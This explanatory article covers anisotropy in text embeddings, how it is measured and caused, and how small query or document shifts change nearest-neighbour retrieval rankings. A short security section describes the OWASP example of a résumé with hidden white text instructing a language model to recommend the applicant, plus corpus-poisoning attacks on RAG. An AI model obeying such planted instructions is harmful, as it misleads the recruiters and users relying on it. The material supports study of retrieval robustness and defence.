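# Anisotropy of text embeddings and the sensitivity of nearest-neighbour retrieval to small shifts

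## What are text embeddings, and what does it mean for them to be anisotropic?

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model, the encoder, computes from a piece of text. Training adjusts the encoder until texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The numbers can be read as coordinates, which makes each text a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a cat asleep on a sofa and another about a dog resting on a couch. Their vectors point in nearly the same direction, while the vector for a sentence about a falling stock market is far from both. Common models produce between 384 and 3,072 numbers per text, but some produce more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) analyses embeddings from Nvidia's Nemotron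 with 4,096.

Embeddings are spread unevenly through this space. They tend to point in roughly the same direction, and they vary much more along some directions than others. Researchers call both kinds of unevenness anisotropy. An embedding-based search engine ranks documents by the positions of their vectors, so anisotropy may affect how easily a small shift changes its results.

### How a search system ranks by embeddings

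Dense retrieval is search that compares the embedding of a query with the embeddings of documents. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. The encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network computes one vector per token. A pooling step then reduces these to a single vector for the whole text. Encoders descended from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, usually keep the vector of a special opening token or average all the vectors. Encoders built from newer large language models often keep the last token's vector. In those models, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can draw on the whole text.

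The encoder processes the query and each document separately. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that this lets an operator compute all the document vectors in advance, so a new query requires one pass through the encoder and a fast search over the stored vectors. Operators usually first cut long documents into chunks of perhaps 100 to 1,000 tokens and embed each chunk separately.

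Two formulas for the score dominate. For a query vector $q$ and a document vector $d$, the dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and the cosine divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$q\cdot d=\sum_i q_i d_i, \qquad \cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If every vector has length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, as it does for the 1,024-number embeddings in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026). The squared distance between a query vector $q$ and a document vector $d$ is then $2-2\,q\cdot d$, so the highest-scoring document is also the nearest one. Most current encoders produce unit-length vectors. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, checked 29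 models and found unit-length output in 28. Where lengths vary, the dot product favours long vectors, while the cosine is unaffected by length.

The system sorts the documents by score and returns the top k, say five or twenty. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every document's score doesn't change the results.

Large language models could judge relevance directly, but they cost far more to run than embedding models. Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, compared ten large language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The best of each kind scored within 0.4 points of each other on average, though the language models did better on retrieval that needs reasoning. Running the benchmark once cost 154 US dollars with a language model and 11 cents with an embedding model of comparable quality.

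### Why the ranking matters for security

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system passes only the top-ranked chunks to a language model, which uses them to answer the user's question. Anyone who can influence the ranking can therefore influence the answer. A central point of *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is that an attacker can do this without altering the model or the user's prompt.

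OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes a job applicant who uses white text on a résumé's white background to tell a language model to recommend them. The screening system stores the résumé and retrieves it when a recruiter asks about the applicant, and the model then follows the hidden instruction. OWASP's 2026 list still includes vector and embedding weaknesses among its ten risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

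The résumé attack hardly depends on geometry, because a question about the applicant will retrieve the applicant's résumé anyway. Geometry matters more when an attacker's page competes with thousands of legitimate pages on the same subject. The attacker's page has to outscore them before the language model reads it, and the arrangement of the vectors affects how hard that is.

### The shape of a cloud of embeddings

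If each text were represented by only two numbers, a collection of documents would be a cloud of dots on a plane. Suppose the cloud is a long, thin ellipse, tilted at 45 degrees and some way from the origin. The mean vector $\mu$ is the arrow from the origin to the middle of the cloud. Subtracting $\mu$ from every dot, which is called centring, moves the middle of the cloud to the origin without changing the cloud's shape.

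The covariance matrix describes the shape. For $N$ embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_N$ it is

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(e_i-\mu)(e_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance along any direction $v$ of length 1 is $v^{\top}\Sigma v$. The matrix scales vectors in some directions without turning them: $\Sigma v_k=\lambda_k v_k$. As *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) explains, these eigenvectors $v_k$ are the principal directions of the data, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along its direction. On the sheet of paper, they are the long and short axes of the ellipse. If both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 along the line where the coordinates are equal and 0.2 perpendicular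 to it. The cloud then has nine times as much variance along its length as across its width, so it is about three times as long as it is wide.

Embeddings with 1,024 coordinates have 1,024 principal directions, all at right angles to one another. If a direction's eigenvalue is close to zero, the documents barely differ along it, and it is called a low-variance direction. *Semantic burstiness* cautions that principal directions maximise variance rather than interpretability, so a small eigenvalue does not prove that a direction is meaningless.

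### Two things under one name

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) reported two separate properties of single-word vectors. The vectors shared a large common vector, up to half as long as an average word vector. Once Mu and Viswanath had removed it, most of what remained lay in about eight of 300 directions. Later writers have used "anisotropy" for either property, sometimes without saying which one they mean.

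When people speak of a "narrow cone", they mean the shared vector, or common component. The phrase goes back to work such as *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of words. In the last layer of the language model GPT-2, that average was almost 1. *CASE* (2025) measures much the same property using the cosine between each embedding and the mean vector. Values clustered near 1 indicate that the embeddings all point in nearly the same direction.

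Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, object that none of this is anisotropy. They define a cloud as isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction, so isotropy depends only on the covariance matrix and not on the mean. Centring a cloud can lower the average cosine from near 1 to near 0 without changing the cloud's shape. Their measure, IsoScore, runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on how evenly the variance is spread.

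The mathematical definition is on their side, but usage has not followed. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, defines anisotropy in the abstract as variance concentrated in a few dominant directions, and a page later as vectors that bunch up in a narrow part of the space. Li and colleagues keep the two apart as "angular uniformity" and "variance uniformity" and measure each separately, which seems the only safe course, since either can occur without the other. Four documents with two coordinates each are enough to show it:

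| Documents | Mean vector | Variance along the two axes | Mean cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0), (9, 0) | (10, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.995 | 1 |
| (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1), (−10, −1) | (0, 0) | 100 and 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

The documents in the upper row all point the same way, forming an extremely narrow cone, but they scatter equally in both directions around their mean. Those in the lower row have no common component, and nearly all their variance lies along one axis. Judged only by mean cosine (computed here over all pairs, including each document with itself), the upper cloud is anisotropic and the lower one isotropic, while IsoScore classifies them the other way round.

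### A long component with little variance

Embeddings can have a large component along a direction without varying along it. Suppose each document's embedding has three coordinates. The first is always 0.8, and the other two lie anywhere on a circle of radius 0.6, so every vector has length 1. The first coordinate accounts for 0.64 of each vector's squared length, more than the other two together, but its variance is zero because it is the same for every document.

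*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) uses the identity behind this. The average squared length of a set of vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their total variance. For unit-length embeddings the sum is 1, so a larger common component leaves less variance between documents. In the example, the remaining variance is 0.36. Ren and colleagues measured mean lengths from 0.19 to 0.86 in real encoders, which correspond to total variances from about 0.96 down to 0.26. The squared length of the mean is also the average cosine of two texts drawn independently, so even unrelated texts tend to have high cosine similarity when the common component is large.

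The common component $\mu$ does not affect the ranking. A document's score is the sum of $q\cdot\mu$, which is the same for every document, and $q\cdot(d-\mu)$, which determines the order. A search engine whose scores all fall between 0.75 and 0.90 may therefore still rank documents well.

Whether the mean direction has low variance has to be measured for each encoder. Ren and colleagues tested five models and found that the common claim that the first principal component of sentence embeddings is their mean holds only for uncentred data, where the large mean dominates. After centring, the direction of greatest variance was almost at right angles to the mean in three of the models, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.07. In the other two, the cosines were 0.27 and 0.51. The mean direction is therefore not the direction of greatest variance in those first three models, but the cosines don't show whether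 its variance is moderate or very low.

### Three kinds of shift

A user can change a query by mistyping a word, using a synonym or rephrasing the question, and an attacker can change it by appending words chosen to retrieve false documents. Any of these changes moves the query's vector and so alters its score with every document. Editing a document already in the collection moves only that document's vector, so one score changes for each query. Adding a document moves no existing vector, but the new document may push another out of the top k. Xu and colleagues count 64 papers mainly about attacks on RAG. In 42 of them, the attacker tampers with the stored knowledge before retrieval, mostly by inserting or editing texts. In only five does the attacker tamper with the query, the ranking or the retriever.

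The difference matters because the same shift can have opposite effects. Documents A = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0.8, 0, 0.6) from the three-coordinate example score 0.898 and 0.892 against the query (0.8, 0.43, 0.42).

- Move the query by 0.1 along the first axis, the one all documents share. Both scores rise by 0.08 and A stays ahead.
- Move the query by only 0.02 down on the second axis and 0.02 up on the third. Now B leads, by 0.904 to 0.886.
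- Leave the query alone and move B by 0.1 along the first axis. B's score jumps to 0.972 and it overtakes A. If the system rescales B to length 1 afterwards, as most do, B's score falls back to 0.8986, and its lead nearly vanishes.
- Insert a new document whose vector matches the query's. It scores about 1 and takes first place, while A and B keep their scores.

The numbers are so close because the two documents started with a small score gap, which is the difference between their scores for the same query. A shift has to close that gap before the documents can swap places.

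The meaning of "small" also depends on the kind of change. For a query or an edited document, it can mean a short distance in the embedding space. This distance may not match the size of the edit, since a one-letter typo may move a vector a long way and a full rewrite may hardly move it. An inserted document has no earlier position to measure from, so an attack that inserts documents is small if it needs only a few. Li and colleagues, for example, add ten or fifty to collections of millions. An attacker usually can't choose a vector's coordinates directly and has to write a text, whose position the encoder determines.

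Whether the top results are most sensitive to small shifts along low-variance directions depends on conditions including which vector moves and whether the system rescales it. These directions may be the weak point because real documents differ little along them, so even a modest shift is large compared with the documents' spread. In the example, the first axis has no variance, and shifting the query along it left the order unchanged, but shifting a single document along it reversed the order.

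## How unevenly is variance spread in real embedding models, and why?

An embedding cloud has hundreds or thousands of principal directions. Researchers condense its shape into single numbers, and each number leaves out something different.

### Five measures

The mean cosine, which Rudman and colleagues compute over 100,000 random pairs, reflects only the component the embeddings share. For unit-length embeddings, it is the squared length of the mean vector.

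Other measures ignore the mean and use the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$ of the covariance matrix. The variance share of the leading direction is $\lambda_1/\sum_i\lambda_i$, and the effective rank is one divided by that share:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}.$$

If the leading direction holds a tenth of the variance, the effective rank is 10, however the other nine tenths are distributed.

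IsoScore takes every eigenvalue into account. Rudman and colleagues rescale the list of eigenvalues to length $\sqrt{n}$, measure its distance from a list of $n$ ones (the result for perfectly even variance) and convert that distance into a score from 0 to 1. Their formula has several steps, but the algebra simplifies to

$$P=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{IsoScore}=\frac{P-1}{n-1}.$$

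$P$ is the participation ratio, a count of the directions in use. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, $P=k$, so equal variance in five of nine directions and none in the rest gives an IsoScore of 0.5. $P$ always lies between $r$ and $r^2$.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, even if the cloud bends. Points along a coiled wire have intrinsic dimension 1, although they vary in three directions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimate it with TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a $d$-dimensional cloud of locally even density, the second neighbour is more than $x$ times as far away as the first for a fraction $x^{-d}$ of the points. The second neighbour is therefore more than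 twice as far away for half the points in one dimension and for about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. When intrinsic dimension is high, most points have two nearest neighbours at almost the same distance. At a value of 36, which is typical of the document embeddings discussed below, half the points have a second neighbour less than 2% farther away than the first.

### Where the measures disagree

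Suppose three encoders each produce 101 numbers per text, with a total variance of 100:

| Encoder | Eigenvalues | Leading share | Effective rank | IsoScore | Directions with no variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one of 10, a hundred of 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 0.54 | 0 |
| B | ten of 10, the rest 0 | 10% | 10 | 0.09 | 91 |
| C | fifty-five of 1.82, the rest 0 | 1.8% | 55 | 0.54 | 46 |

Encoder A's variance looks highly concentrated by its effective rank, which is 10 out of a possible 101, but fairly even by its IsoScore. The effective rank depends only on the largest direction's share of the variance, which is 10%, while IsoScore also reflects the other hundred directions, which share the remaining 90% equally.

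Neither effective rank nor IsoScore shows how many low-variance directions a model has. In the table, A and B have the same effective rank, but B has 91 empty directions and A has none. A and C have the same IsoScore, but 46 of C's directions are empty. Counting the low-variance directions and measuring their variances requires the full list of eigenvalues. *Spectral Tempering for Embedding Compression in Dense Passage Retrieval* describes that list as heavy-tailed for retrieval embeddings, with a long run of small eigenvalues after the large ones.

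### From the narrow cone to current models

The picture of a narrow cone dates from about 2018 to 2021, when researchers were studying the word vectors inside general-purpose language models such as BERT and GPT-2. These models had not been trained to produce vectors for comparison by cosine. The best-known result became Ethayarajh's finding that the average cosine for GPT-2 was close to 1. Rudman and colleagues later found that the coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector ranged from −32 to 198, so a few very large coordinates largely determined the direction of every vector.

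According to Parupudi, Cai and colleagues reported in 2021 that embedding vectors form clusters that are more isotropic internally than the full set of vectors. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) cites a large 2022 evaluation in which methods for correcting anisotropy did not improve downstream task performance by a statistically significant amount.

Encoders built for search differ from those early models, and from one another. Parupudi measured 19 encoders on sentences from seven datasets. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for "sticky" tokens, which pull similarity scores towards a fixed value, by encoding every entry in a model's vocabulary as a separate text and comparing the results. The table combines both studies' measurements, though the studies may have used different releases of some models. The participation ratios are Parupudi's fractions multiplied by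 the number of coordinates.

| Model | Coordinates | Mean cosine, sentences | Mean cosine, single tokens (standard deviation) | IsoScore, sentences | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (not a search encoder) | 768 | 0.996 | – | 0.002 | 2 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 0.018 | 0.200 (0.107) | 0.370 | 142 |
| all-mpnet-base | 768 | 0.016 | 0.188 (0.089) | 0.222 | 170 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 0.308 | 0.572 (0.048) | 0.124 | 128 |
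| E5-large | 1,024 | 0.696 | 0.731 (0.035) | 0.118 | 122 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.406 | 0.735 (0.058) | 0.008 | 33 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 4,096 | 0.415 | 0.681 (0.060) | 0.028 | 115 |
| E5-small | 384 | – | 0.831 (0.039) | – | – |
| gte-small | 384 | – | 0.787 (0.023) | – | – |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | – | 0.259 (0.248) | – | – |

The modern embedding models in the table do not share a single pattern of anisotropy. The small MiniLM and mpnet encoders have almost no common component, while E5-large has a large one. E5-large is more anisotropic than E5-Mistral by mean cosine, but about fifteen times more isotropic by IsoScore. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer encoders may spread variance differently.

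E5-small's mean cosine for single tokens is among the highest that Chen and colleagues report. Yet Tsukagoshi and Sasano obtained IsoScores of 0.39 to 0.44 for version 2 of the model, the highest in their study. Its vectors share a large component but spread rather evenly around it.

For the same number of directions in use, IsoScore is also lower for embeddings with more coordinates, because it divides the number of directions by the number of coordinates. SFR-Embedding-Mistral scores 0.028 and MiniLM 0.370, a thirteenfold difference, but their participation ratios are similar, at 115 and 142. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that larger models tended to have lower IsoScores. Part of that pattern comes from dividing by a larger number of coordinates.

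Mean cosine depends on the texts as well as the model. In every model that appears in both studies, it is higher for single tokens than for sentences, and for E5-Mistral it rises from 0.41 for sentences to 0.74 for tokens. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) gives values of 0.28, 0.37 and 0.50 for one sentence encoder, SBERT, on three types of input. Averaged token vectors from DeBERTa, a general language model, stayed between 0.93 and 0.97 on the same inputs. A published mean cosine therefore applies to a model on a particular collection, and an operator has to measure it again on their own documents.

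The cosines of gte-small cluster tightly around 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.0225, partly because the variance outside the common component is spread over many directions. The part of each vector outside that component, which alone determines rankings, has a total variance of $1-0.787=0.213$. The variance of the cosine between random unit-length vectors is at least $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, so the participation ratio is at least $(0.213/0.0225)^2$, or about 89 out of 384. A small standard deviation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the space has little room to tell texts apart.

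### How the task changes the shape

Many recent encoders take an instruction along with the text, such as a request to retrieve passages that answer a question. Changing the instruction can change how evenly the variance is spread, even with the same model and texts. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 random texts from English Wikipedia with different instructions. With classification instructions, gte-Qwen2 had an IsoScore of 0.005, equivalent to about 20 directions in use. With the format for retrievable documents, it had an IsoScore of 0.081, or about 290 directions, and the intrinsic dimension rose from 22 to 36.

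Query and document embeddings can also be spread differently within one search system. Embeddings from SFR-Embedding-2, Salesforce's successor to the SFR model in the table, had an intrinsic dimension of 81 and an IsoScore of 0.11 with query instructions, compared with 35 and 0.06 in the document format. Queries may differ noticeably along a direction in which documents barely differ.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano then tested how much of each vector is needed for the tasks by running standard benchmarks with only the first few of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 numbers. Keeping randomly chosen numbers instead gave similar results, so performance did not depend much on which numbers were kept.

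| Numbers kept | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 87.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| 896 | 87.2 | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| 512 | 87.1 | 68.1 | 67.6 |
| 128 | 86.9 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| 32 | 87.2 | 66.1 | 41.4 |
| 8 | 85.7 | 56.1 | 4.8 |

The retrieval score, nDCG@10, rises as relevant documents move closer to the top of the first ten results. Removing three quarters of an embedding's dimensions barely changes this score, but it collapses at sizes that are still enough for classification. Sorting reviews into positive and negative takes only a few distinctions, whereas search has to separate documents on the same subject. The retrieval test used reduced collections with about 250 hard-to-distinguish documents per query, so it does not measure the effect of the same cuts in a collection of millions.

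Search can need many more coordinates than the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings. The document embeddings have an intrinsic dimension of about 36, but 32 coordinates are far too few for search. A curved cloud of points can have few dimensions locally and still need many coordinates to keep its distant parts from overlapping.

### Token frequency and the optimiser

Researchers have tested two proposed causes of anisotropy, the optimiser and the temperature of contrastive training, by changing them and retraining models. The evidence for the other proposed causes is weaker and comes mostly from comparisons between finished models.

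The oldest explanation is that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction, as Gao and colleagues argued in 2019. At each step, a language model computes a vector $h$ from the preceding text, takes its dot product with a stored vector $e_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities $p_i$ for the next token. Training then moves the correct token's vector towards $h$ and all the others away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all its movements are away from the current $h$. Biś and colleagues, who called this the "common enemy effect", showed in 2021 that subtracting the mean vector leaves the token vectors almost isotropic.

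Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out a gap in this account. Each token vector moves in proportion to $(1-p_i)h$ if the token is correct and to $-p_ih$ otherwise. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these movements sum to zero and leave the mean of the vectors unchanged. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is correct, their vectors move in proportion to $+0.5h$, $-0.3h$ and $-0.2h$.

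The mean drifts because of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides each movement by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, which enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually small. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that for token vectors this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, so Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens. If it triples the step of the rarest token in the example, the movements become $+0.5h$, $-0.3h$ and $-0.6h$. They now add up to $-0.4h$, so the mean of the vocabulary shifts away from $h$.

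To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of language models that differed only in the optimiser for the token vectors. Their variant, Coupled Adam, rescales the steps using one average shared by the whole vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, switching to it reduced the length of the mean vector from 82% of the average token vector's length to 3%. Plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale the steps, gave 2%. In the largest run, with 2.6 billion parameters, Coupled Adam reduced it from 41% to 14%. They suspect that the remainder comes from weight tying, the practice of using the same token vectors for input and output, but they did not test that.

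This is the best causal evidence for any source of anisotropy, but its scope is narrow. It covers the common component of language models' token vectors, not unequal variances or embeddings of whole texts. A search encoder starts from such a model, but it is trained a second time and its token vectors pass through many layers before the output, so the evidence may not apply to its embeddings.

### Self-attention

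Anisotropy also appears in models without a large vocabulary, which suggests that rare tokens are not the whole explanation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found high mean cosines in at least one layer of every language model they examined that reads characters or bytes. They found the same in most of the transformers they tested for speech and images. In the speech models, every layer had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Most image networks built from convolutions, an older design without self-attention, were close to isotropic.

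Transformers use self-attention to mix information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector (unrelated to search queries). The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much weight the first token gives to the second. Godey and colleagues propose that useful attention is often sharp, with most of the weight on a few tokens. Sharp attention needs large dot products, which can arise when queries and keys drift along a shared line.

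They tested part of this chain by intervention. They added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block and gradually lengthened that vector. Attention became sharper, and the outputs always had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs. They had only observational evidence for the reverse link, in which a need for sharp attention produces a common component. In saved checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and key moved onto a common line during training while attention sharpened, but nobody prevented one change to see whether the other would still happen.

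Two of the image transformers, MiT and ViT, were exceptions, with low mean cosines. Machina and Mercer argued in 2024 that anisotropy is not inherent to transformers, since large Pythia models are more isotropic than comparable models. They attribute this to the absence of weight tying, which fits Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's suspicion. Self-attention may encourage a common component, but the claim that it makes anisotropy inherent goes further than this evidence.

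### Outsized coordinates

In some models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. Parupudi found that the most variable coordinate holds 41% of the total variance in GPT-2, 15% in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, 2.6% in E5-Mistral and at most 0.5% in the other search encoders. The leading principal direction holds at least as much variance as any one coordinate, so GPT-2's effective rank cannot exceed 2.4.

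These coordinates account for much of the measured anisotropy in language models, but why they arise is less clear. In 2022, Puccetti and colleagues found that they correlate with token frequency, but this correlation does not establish a cause. Parupudi removed the leading directions from the most concentrated encoders, and cosine then agreed better with human judgements of similarity. This shows that the directions distort cosine in those models, but it does not explain why training produces them.

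### Contrastive training

Developers turn a language model into a search encoder mainly through contrastive training. Each example contains a query $q$, a matching document $d^+$ and several non-matching documents, called negatives. Training reduces the loss

$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(q,d^+)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(\cos(q,d_j)/\tau\right)},$$

where the sum runs over the match and all the negatives, and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much a difference in cosine counts. The loss falls when the match moves closer to the query or the negatives move away, and pushing many negatives away spreads the cloud.

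Comparisons before and after training agree with this. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured an IsoScore of 0.019 for BERT-large, using the first token's vector, and 0.161 after contrastive training on a million Wikipedia sentences. Averaging BERT-large's token vectors without contrastive training gave 0.097, so the pooling method also matters. In *Isotropy-Optimized Contrastive Learning for Semantic Course Recommendation* (2026), a small applied study, contrastive training of BERT also lowered the mean similarity and raised the IsoScore. These comparisons change the data, objective and negatives together, so they can't isolate the effect of the negatives.

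Dinu, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of temperature more directly in *Effective Post-Training Embedding Compression via Temperature Control in Contrastive Training*. Higher temperatures produced embeddings with lower intrinsic dimension, which were easier to compress but worse at retrieval. A likely reason is that a low temperature concentrates the training signal on the negatives closest to the query, and separating close neighbours takes many fine distinctions. A high temperature gives distant negatives almost as much weight, and a few broad directions are enough to separate them from the query. In the course-recommendation study, however, very low temperatures made the embeddings unstable, and the best results came at 0.05.

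The loss also helps to explain how a good search encoder can keep a large common component. Adding the same amount to every cosine changes neither the loss nor the ranking. A large common component makes the differences between documents smaller, but a low temperature magnifies them. If the match has a cosine of 0.80 and a negative has 0.75, the formula gives the match about 2.7 times the weight of the negative at a temperature of 0.05, and about 148 times at 0.01. A model can therefore reach a low loss while all its cosines remain high, which may be how E5-small combines a mean cosine above 0.8 with evenly spread variance.

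Contrastive training does not always even out the variance. In Parupudi's measurements, the language model Mistral-7B has an IsoScore of 0.004, and E5-Mistral, its contrastively trained descendant, reaches only 0.008. The mix of training tasks may be one reason. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) conjectures that classification objectives push a model's output towards anisotropy. This is plausible because if training gathers all texts of a class around one point, the points for ten classes span at most nine directions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano obtained narrow clouds with classification instructions, which fits the conjecture, but they did not vary the training objective, so their results show only a correlation.

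## How small a shift can change the nearest neighbour?

The smallest shift that closes the score gap between the top-ranked document and another document depends on the size of the gap and the distance between the two documents.

### The flipping condition

Suppose document $x$ outscores document $y$ for the query $q$. The score gap is $g=q\cdot x-q\cdot y=q\cdot(x-y)$. If the query moves by $\delta$, the gap becomes

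$$(q+\delta)\cdot(x-y)=g-\delta\cdot(y-x),$$

so $y$ overtakes $x$ when $\delta\cdot(y-x)>g$. For a shift of a given length, the left side is largest when $\delta$ points from $x$ towards $y$. It then equals the length of the shift times the distance between the documents. The shortest shift that brings the two documents level is therefore

$$\delta_{\min}=\frac{g}{\lVert x-y\rVert},$$

and any longer shift in that direction reverses their order. Documents A and B from the three-coordinate example have a gap of 0.006 and lie 0.849 apart, so a query shift of 0.0071 is enough. Lowering the query's second coordinate by 0.005 and raising its third by 0.005 produces an exact tie. Rescaling the query to length 1 afterwards makes no difference, because it multiplies every score by the same number.

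A shift in any other direction has to be longer to reverse the order of the two documents, and a shift at right angles to the line between them never does. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given line. *𝑑X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) proves that the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a given line has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/n$ in $n$ dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, a typical cosine is 1/32, so a random shift has to be about 32 times as long as one along the line.

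If document $y$ moves instead of the query, its score changes by $q\cdot\delta$. The shortest shift that closes the gap points along the query and, for a unit-length query, is as long as the gap, which is 0.006 in the example. If the system rescales the moved document to length 1, the document has to move about 0.013, because only the part of the shift that changes the vector's direction affects the score.

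### From one pair to a whole result list

When a system returns the top k documents, the set stays the same only if every document in it still scores higher than every document outside it. *PAGR* (2026), which proposes a retrieval framework for language models, shows that this holds if a disturbance changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$ and the scores at ranks k and k+1 differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the document at rank k loses $\varepsilon$ and the one at rank k+1 gains $\varepsilon$.

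For unit-length documents, a query shift changes each score by at most the shift's length, so it cannot reverse the order of two documents whose scores differ by more than twice that length. This guarantee is cautious because a query shift moves the scores of neighbouring documents partly together. For A and B, it covers shifts of up to 0.003, less than half the 0.0071 that a reversal requires. *PAGR* recommends reporting the gap at the boundary alongside the scores, but adds that stability is not evidence of correctness. An encoder with a systematic bias, for example, can return the same wrong documents every time.

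A lower-ranked document can be easier to move into first place than the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up trails the top document by 0.01 in score and is nearly a copy of it, only 0.1 away. Moving it into first place takes a shift of 0.1. A third document that trails the top one by 0.02 but lies 0.8 away from it needs a shift of only 0.025. Score gaps alone can therefore mislead about sensitivity, especially in collections with many near-duplicates.

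### What a common component changes

A common component makes score gaps smaller, but it also brings the documents closer together, and the two effects partly cancel. To see by how much, write each unit-length vector as a shared part plus an individual part:

$$q=a\,m+b\,t,\qquad x=a\,m+b\,r,\qquad y=a\,m+b\,s.$$

Here $m$ is the direction that all the vectors share, and $t$, $r$ and $s$ are unit vectors at right angles to it, with $a^2+b^2=1$. If the individual parts average out to zero, the mean cosine is $a^2$. The shared part drops out of every difference between documents, which leaves

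$$g=b^2\,t\cdot(r-s),\qquad \lVert x-y\rVert=b\,\lVert r-s\rVert,\qquad \delta_{\min}=b\,\frac{t\cdot(r-s)}{\lVert r-s\rVert}.$$

The gap shrinks in proportion to $b^2$, because the individual parts of both the query and the documents are smaller. The effect of a query shift of fixed length shrinks only in proportion to $b$, because it depends only on the difference between the documents. The length of the shortest shift that flips their order therefore shrinks in proportion to $b$. Chen and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.83 for E5-small on single tokens, which gives $b\approx0.41$. The table applies the formula to that value and to three of Parupudi's sentence measurements.

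| Model and texts | Mean cosine | Score gaps, compared with no common component | Shortest flipping shift, compared with no common component |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6, sentences | 0.02 | 98% | 99% |
| E5-Mistral-7B, sentences | 0.41 | 59% | 77% |
| E5-large, sentences | 0.70 | 30% | 55% |
| E5-small, single tokens | 0.83 | 17% | 41% |

Each percentage compares a model with a hypothetical version that has the same individual parts but no common component. The percentages can't be used to rank the four models by robustness, because the individual parts also differ between models.

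A smaller shift can change the nearest neighbour when embeddings lie in a narrow cloud, but whether this matters depends on what causes the shift. If a user mistypes a word, the encoder places the altered query in the same cloud as everything else. The common component cancels out when embeddings are subtracted, so the differences between them are scaled by $b$, and the difference made by the typo probably is too. The ranking is more fragile only if the disturbance stays the same size while the cloud shrinks.

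Compressed scores therefore do not change rankings by themselves. According to the Hugging Face model card for *multilingual e5 base*, one of the E5 encoders, cosines between about 0.7 and 1.0 are normal and should not be a problem.

### Rounding

Rounding errors do not shrink when embeddings are closer together. BF16, a 16-bit number format that many systems use to save time and memory, represents numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.0039. This allows only about 77 different scores between 0.7 and 1.0, so documents with slightly different scores end up tied.

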